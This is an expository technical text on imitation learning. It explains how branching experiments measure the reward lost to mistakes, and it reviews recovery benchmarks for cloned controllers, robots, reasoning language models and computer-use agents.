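An experimenter who can save and restore an environment's state can use branching to measure directly how much reward a mistake loses. The experimenter starts two copies from the same state. In one, the expert acts until the episode ends. In the other, the experimenter forces one wrong action before the expert takes over. The difference in total reward is a sample of the losses whose maximum is μ. To sample the learner-side recovery cost λ instead, the experimenter takes the state from one of the expert's runs and lets the clone act after the first step in both copies.

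### What branches can measure

Although μ and λ are maxima, the average loss over many branches is often more useful. In LOOP with H = 100, forcing the wrong move on the first step loses 1 reward if the expert continues and 94 if the clone that stays in s₂ continues. If the mistake is forced at a random step, that clone loses 48 on average. With ε = 0.001, the clone makes 0.1 mistakes per episode on the expert's states, and 0.1 × 48 = 4.8, which is its imitation gap. Using the maximum of 94 would overestimate the gap as 9.4. By the performance difference lemma, the average gives the exact gap, provided the experimenter forces the same mistakes in the same states as the clone would make them.

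Branches can also show how the loss grows with the horizon while the horizon itself stays fixed. The clone that goes back at once loses 1 whether 10 or 90 steps remain after the mistake, while the clone that stays loses about 10 with 10 steps left and 86 with 90. If mistakes are rare, a branch loss that doesn't depend on the remaining time implies linear growth, and one that rises in proportion to it implies quadratic growth. This works only up to the longest episode tested, because slower recoveries look like permanent losses.

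Sampling can easily miss the maximum loss. If one in 1,000 mistakes leads into a trap, a random sample of 1,000 branches has a 37% chance of including none of them. After 3,000 harmless branches, an experimenter can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of such mistakes are disastrous, but the maximum loss μ could still be H. Sampling limits the average loss much more tightly. With H = 2,000, disasters that rare add at most about two units of reward to the average loss per mistake.

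Chance can also make the maximum look too large. Suppose an expert completes a task half the time, and a mistake makes no difference. With five runs per branch, the expert will succeed in every run without the mistake and fail in every run with it in about one of every 1,000 states. An experimenter who tests 1,000 states and reports the largest loss may therefore report a catastrophic loss from a harmless mistake. Repeating the worst cases with fresh runs removes this error. Using the same random numbers in both branches, where the simulator allows it, reduces the noise.

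### Why good benchmark scores settle little

The best-known simulator results compare ordinary scores, without branching. In 2021, Spencer and colleagues cloned trained agents on seven standard control tasks, using 25 recorded episodes per task and seven random seeds. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, the clone scored 5,349 and the expert 5,496. In HalfCheetah, the clone scored slightly higher than the expert. The weakest result was in the four-legged Ant, where the clone scored 3,353 and the expert 4,186, but the expert's own scores varied by about 1,000. Spencer and colleagues also repeated experiments from earlier papers that had reported poor results for cloning, and got reasonable results with better optimization and different model classes.

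In 2024, Foster and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps. They rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was 1 at every horizon. A constant loss on their scale therefore means linear growth in the units used here. The loss was roughly constant in Walker2d and fell with the horizon in BeamRider, an Atari game. They suspect that it fell because longer recordings contain proportionally more examples.

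Both results are consistent with an environment where the clone makes mistakes and recovers from them. They are also consistent with a realizable expert that the clone copies so well that it makes hardly any mistakes. Foster and colleagues ensured realizability by giving the clone the expert's network architecture, starting from new random weights. Under realizability and parameter sharing, their theory predicts at most linear growth even when the clone can't recover from a mistake, so the results don't show whether mistakes were recoverable.

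The Walker2d scores are ambiguous for the same reason. The clone lost 2.7% of the reward, but it may have failed badly in a few episodes or lost a little in all of them. Its scores varied by 634, compared with 89 for the expert, which fits occasional falls better than a small steady loss. In the standard version of the task a fall ends the episode, so errors in Walker2d aren't obviously recoverable.

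Foster and colleagues' other two tasks are more informative because mistakes in them are permanent. In one, a car must steer around obstacles to a goal, and a collision puts it in a state it cannot leave. The clone's loss rose only slightly with the horizon, which suggests that it copied the expert accurately, since it could not recover from a collision. In the other, a small language model must close a sequence of brackets in the right order, and the loss clearly rose with the horizon. Foster and colleagues attribute this rise to the expert's policy becoming more complex as the sequences get longer, and the expert network's weights did grow much more than in the car task. But a wrong closing bracket also makes the whole sequence wrong, whatever follows, so this may have contributed to the rise.

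To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to vary their proposed causes independently. It could first run the expert and force a wrong action at a fixed rate. How the loss grows with H would then depend only on the environment and the expert's recovery. Letting the clone continue after each forced mistake would add the effect of the clone's recovery. The experimenter could then train two learners, one able to represent the expert and one too limited to do so, on a version of Walker2d where the walker gets up after a fall and another where it stays down. If accurate copying is what matters, the capable learner should do well in both versions. The limited learner's loss should grow linearly in the first version and quadratically in the second, at least until most episodes contain a fall. Song and colleagues varied what their learners could observe, but not what happened after a mistake.

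Spencer and colleagues had asked for similar benchmarks, in which the expert and learner use different model classes and the demonstrations cover enough states. They also wanted researchers to count how often the learner disagrees with the expert in the states the learner visits, and to compare new methods with carefully tuned behavioral cloning and DAgger rather than with random play and the expert.

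### Testing recovery in simulated control

Some later papers start the learner in a bad state and observe what it does. *Beyond Conservatism*, from September 2026, does this in PointMaze to check how well its score predicts recovery. A state counts as recoverable if the policy gets back close to the expert's path within 15 steps, as measured by true distances in the maze, which are not available to the score.

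The measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen recoverable state above a randomly chosen unrecoverable one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With longer simulated runs, the AUROC moved closer to that of a predictor using the true distances. Under this label, a policy that needs 16 steps to return counts as a failure even if it loses little reward.

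To collect new data guided by this score, a separate exploring policy takes over for 150 steps of a full 500-step episode. The main policy then trains in the improved model of the environment. The closest comparison is CMIL, an earlier method that gives its main policy the same training objective but has no explorer. These are averages over three random seeds:

| | CMIL | With recovery-guided exploration |
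|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, success | 41% | 100% |
| PointMaze with delayed actions, success | 30% | 100% |
| PointMaze with pushes or altered physics, success | 16% | 47% |
| Walker Run, return | 421 | 594 |
| Handle Press, success | 75% | 70% |

The CMIL policy often overshot a turn in PointMaze and hit the wall, in an area where its training data contained few recoveries. When the researchers removed the recovery score and let the explorer seek out any state that the model predicted poorly, performance later in training got worse, most clearly in PointMaze and Walker Run. The maze and the expert were the same throughout, so μ did not change, and the gain from the recovery score must come from the learner. The learner probably recovered better after mistakes, though an improved model could also have led it to make fewer.

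A robotics benchmark from November, *FailPoint-X* (2026), starts from real failures instead. It restarts robot policies three times from each of 240 failure states that were not in their training data. Policies trained on recordings of people taking over from a failing robot recovered more often than the restarted base policy at every time limit from 100 to 1,800 steps. In the main comparison, which the researchers had fixed in advance, the recovery rate within 1,200 steps was 29.4 percentage points higher (95% interval 16.9 to 44.7).

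The time limit affected which method looked best. IDQL-R2 did better than plain cloning of the takeovers at 100 and 200 steps, but worse from 400 steps on. A benchmark with a short limit would have ranked the policy that recovers quickly above the one that recovers more often.

*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) proposes a test, in the CARLA driving simulator, of how far off course a cloned driver can start and still recover. The test places the car one, two or three metres from the centre of the lane and turns it by up to 30 degrees. The car passes if it gets within half a metre of the centre and five degrees of the right heading in five seconds, and stays there for a second without a collision. The largest displacements are about ten times those in the demonstrations. The author had seen the clone return to the road after leaving it, but had not yet run the test.

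Only a few of these studies vary the length of the task. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) does so with 1,503 simulated household-style tasks for embodied agents, a third of which begin after something has gone wrong. A policy trained only on demonstrations succeeded in 24.1% of tasks with up to ten subtasks and in 13.8% of longer ones. Training that included recovery raised these rates to 38.9% and 29.4%. The success rate on long tasks therefore rose from 57% to 76% of the rate on short tasks. One would expect this if mistakes had become less harmful, but the training may also have prevented some mistakes, and the rates combine tasks with and without an initial error.

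### When the mistake stays in the text

A language model's state is the whole text so far, so after a mistake it never returns to a state from a clean demonstration, even if it later corrects the mistake. It can still recover value by noticing the error and reaching the right answer. A test of recoverability therefore has to compare chances of success, because checking whether the model has returned to the expert's states, as in PointMaze, would count every mistake as permanent.

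Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed*, ran such a comparison in August on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The student model had 9 billion parameters and the teacher had 27 billion. They selected 200 states in which the student had just made an error and ran two kinds of branch from each. In one, the teacher continued from the error, and in the other, they deleted the error and resampled from the point before it. Both had the same remaining budget of steps and text. The teacher serves as the expert, so the test is close to sampling the losses behind μ.

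A state counted as recoverable if at least half of the continuations succeeded. It counted as "irreversible-but-avoidable" if at most a quarter of the continuations succeeded but at least half of the rollbacks did. All other states counted as ambiguous.

| | States | Success rate of continuing minus rolling back |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | 65 | +0.185 |
| Irreversible but avoidable | 34 | −1.000 |
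| Ambiguous | 101 | Not reported |

An average of exactly −1 means that in all 34 states every rollback succeeded and every continuation failed. This is the largest possible loss when the only reward is 1 for a correct answer. For this teacher and budget, μ is therefore close to its maximum, even though nearly twice as many errors were repairable. This result should be treated with some caution because the labels come from the same kind of outcomes that the averages summarize. If each branch was run only once, every state in the second group would score −1 by definition.

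The rule selects states where continuing went well, which is partly luck, so the positive figure for recoverable states doesn't imply that errors help. The ambiguous group can be large because the teacher solves only half of these problems from the start, and an error makes no difference when the teacher would have failed anyway.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between student and teacher predicts which errors are repairable. On 99 states from 18 groups of tasks, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.39, worse than guessing. This is direct evidence that how strongly two policies disagree in a state is separate from how much the disagreement harms the outcome. A score based on trial branches reached an AUROC of 1.00 on other branches from the same states, which shows that the outcomes repeat. However, each score requires extra teacher runs, so predicting outcomes this way takes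 additional computation.

They then used the labels in training, where the student kept its flawed text after a recoverable error and learned from the teacher's correction, but went back to the point before the error if it was irreversible. On 60 held-out problems, the student solved 58.3%, compared with 49.2% for the best baseline. Removing the rule for keeping recoverable errors lowered the figure to 48.3%, while removing the rollback rule lowered it to 55.0%. Examples of repairing a mistake seem to have helped more than avoiding hopeless continuations. But the full method used about three times as much teacher text as the baselines, which could account for part of its lead.

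### Software agents that inherit an error

Agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface can change both their own history and the machine. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such agents can recover from errors, using a benchmark of 1,216 cases built from about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents. Human experts found the step that caused each failure and fixed any unrelated mistakes before it. Each case replays the correct steps, the error and zero, one, three or five of the steps that followed. An agent then takes over and tries to finish the task. This resembles the branch behind λ, because the error happens on a correct path and the agent under test continues the run.

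| Success after taking over | 0 steps later | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | Noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| GPT 5.1 | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |
| Jedi-7B with GPT 5.1 | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 50.3% |
| RoTS-32B | 49.7% | 41.8% | 36.5% | 33.2% | 58.8% |

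All five of these agents did worse the longer the error had gone uncorrected. Bu and colleagues suggest that this is because the machine drifts further from the goal and the recorded history misleads the agent. Noticing the error was not enough to ensure success. GPT 5.1 noticed about a third of the errors both alone and when paired with Jedi-7B, a model that locates the right place to click, but the pair succeeded more than twice as often as GPT 5.1 alone.

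To get the recovery cost λ from these success rates, one would have to subtract each rate from the same agent's success rate at the same point without the error. Without that baseline, an agent that completes 34% of the tasks after an error may have lost a great deal or almost nothing. Bu and colleagues describe the zero-step condition in one place as the moment just after the error and in another as the correct steps alone. It would provide the baseline only under the second description.

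The kind of mistake mattered as much as the delay. Averaged over agents, success was 45% after typing errors, 43% after clicks on the wrong button or menu, and 13% after work on the wrong file, slide or range of cells. Typing errors and wrong clicks usually show on the screen at once, while work on the wrong file can look normal.

Bu and colleagues also compared sources of recovery examples, holding the training set at 100,000 examples. When 10,000 of these showed people correcting their own errors, the model succeeded after 11.5% of errors. When they replaced those with recoveries from errors that agents had made, the figure rose to 19.5%. People and agents make different mistakes, so human corrections cover the wrong states. The best share of recovery examples was about 10% of the training set, and at 30% the model did worse on ordinary tasks than one trained without them.

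Longer demonstrations may supply some of the missing examples. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents that work through text commands, using 36 tasks. The agent trained on the shortest demonstrations made an error and then repaired it in 27 successful runs, compared with 42 for an agent trained with a demonstration length limit four times as high. Successful runs in which the agent avoided the problem in advance also rose, from 42 to 54.

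### Getting back to an earlier state

An agent could also try to put the machine back as it was. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested this in October on OSWorld and on WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows. Their test has four steps:

1. They take a successful run and replay its actions three times, keeping it only if all three replays succeed.
2. They restore a state from the middle of the run and instruct the agent to go off track, for one step in the short version of the test.
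3. The agent gets a limited number of steps from the resulting state.
4. They replay the rest of the original actions. The agent has recovered if the task still succeeds and the screen had matched the earlier one almost exactly.

The replay detects differences that a screenshot would miss, such as a changed configuration file. Agents rarely passed without an instruction to go back. On OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed in 27% of cases with a limit of two steps and in 6% with a limit of ten. The rates for GPT-5.4 were 18% and 5%, and EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained specifically for computer use, stayed at or below 2%.

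Recovery probably became rarer with more time because the agents were still trying to finish the task. An agent that undoes its error in two steps and then carries on has left the target state by step ten. It fails the test but may complete the task, much as a delayed agent on the ring of 12 places never catches up but loses almost nothing. The rates are therefore evidence of how often agents restore a state, and an estimate of λ based on them can be far too high.

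When Bang and colleagues told the agents to restore the earlier state, the success rate rose by about 18 percentage points on average. The gains were smaller for the two models with extensive training on computer tasks. Bang and colleagues suspect that training on runs that only move forward weakens the ability to go back. This explanation fits the coverage argument, but it rests on only two models.

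Restoring a state is useful only if the agent can do it reliably. In one experiment the researchers did it for the agent. They took 83 failed runs by EvoCUA-32B, restored an intermediate state and let the agent try again. This worked better than starting over, especially with few retries. When agents had to do their own restoring during full OSWorld tasks, the effect was small:

| | Success without recovery step | Success with recovery step |
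|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |

Each figure averages only two runs, and for some figures the two runs differ by as much as the apparent effect. Still, the transcripts show how a failed recovery attempt can do harm. In one, a terminal window covered the screen after the attempt, but the agent carried on as if the earlier font menu were still open.

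### Actions that cannot be undone

Bang and colleagues list three ways to return to an earlier state without relying on the agent, and each has limits. A full reset is rarely possible on a live website or a person's own computer. Replaying the earlier actions requires a reset first and takes longer as the task grows. Undo commands such as a browser's back button work mainly on the web, and only 13% of the tasks in OSWorld and 21% of those in WindowsAgentArena are web tasks. Some damage is also invisible. For example, an agent that tidies a folder may finish the job but overwrite files that the user wanted to keep.

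A sent email, a completed payment and a deleted file without a backup are all irreversible, but the harm they do can vary widely. A second email can correct a wrong meeting time and a shop may refund a mistaken order, but a leaked password or a lost manuscript may have no such remedy. As with the one-way door into an equally good room, μ depends on how much value the expert can still get afterwards.

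Branching tests are likely to underestimate these costs. They require a state that the experimenter can restore, which excludes most actions that affect the outside world. Bang and colleagues left out tasks that needed a Google Drive account, and their replay check removed about a third of the remaining runs. Scoring can also miss damage, because an automatic checker usually looks only for the result the user requested. An overwritten file doesn't lower the score unless the checker examines that file. A developer can replace the outside world with a simulated mail server or bank and assign a penalty to each harmful action, but the measured μ then depends on the penalties the developer chose.
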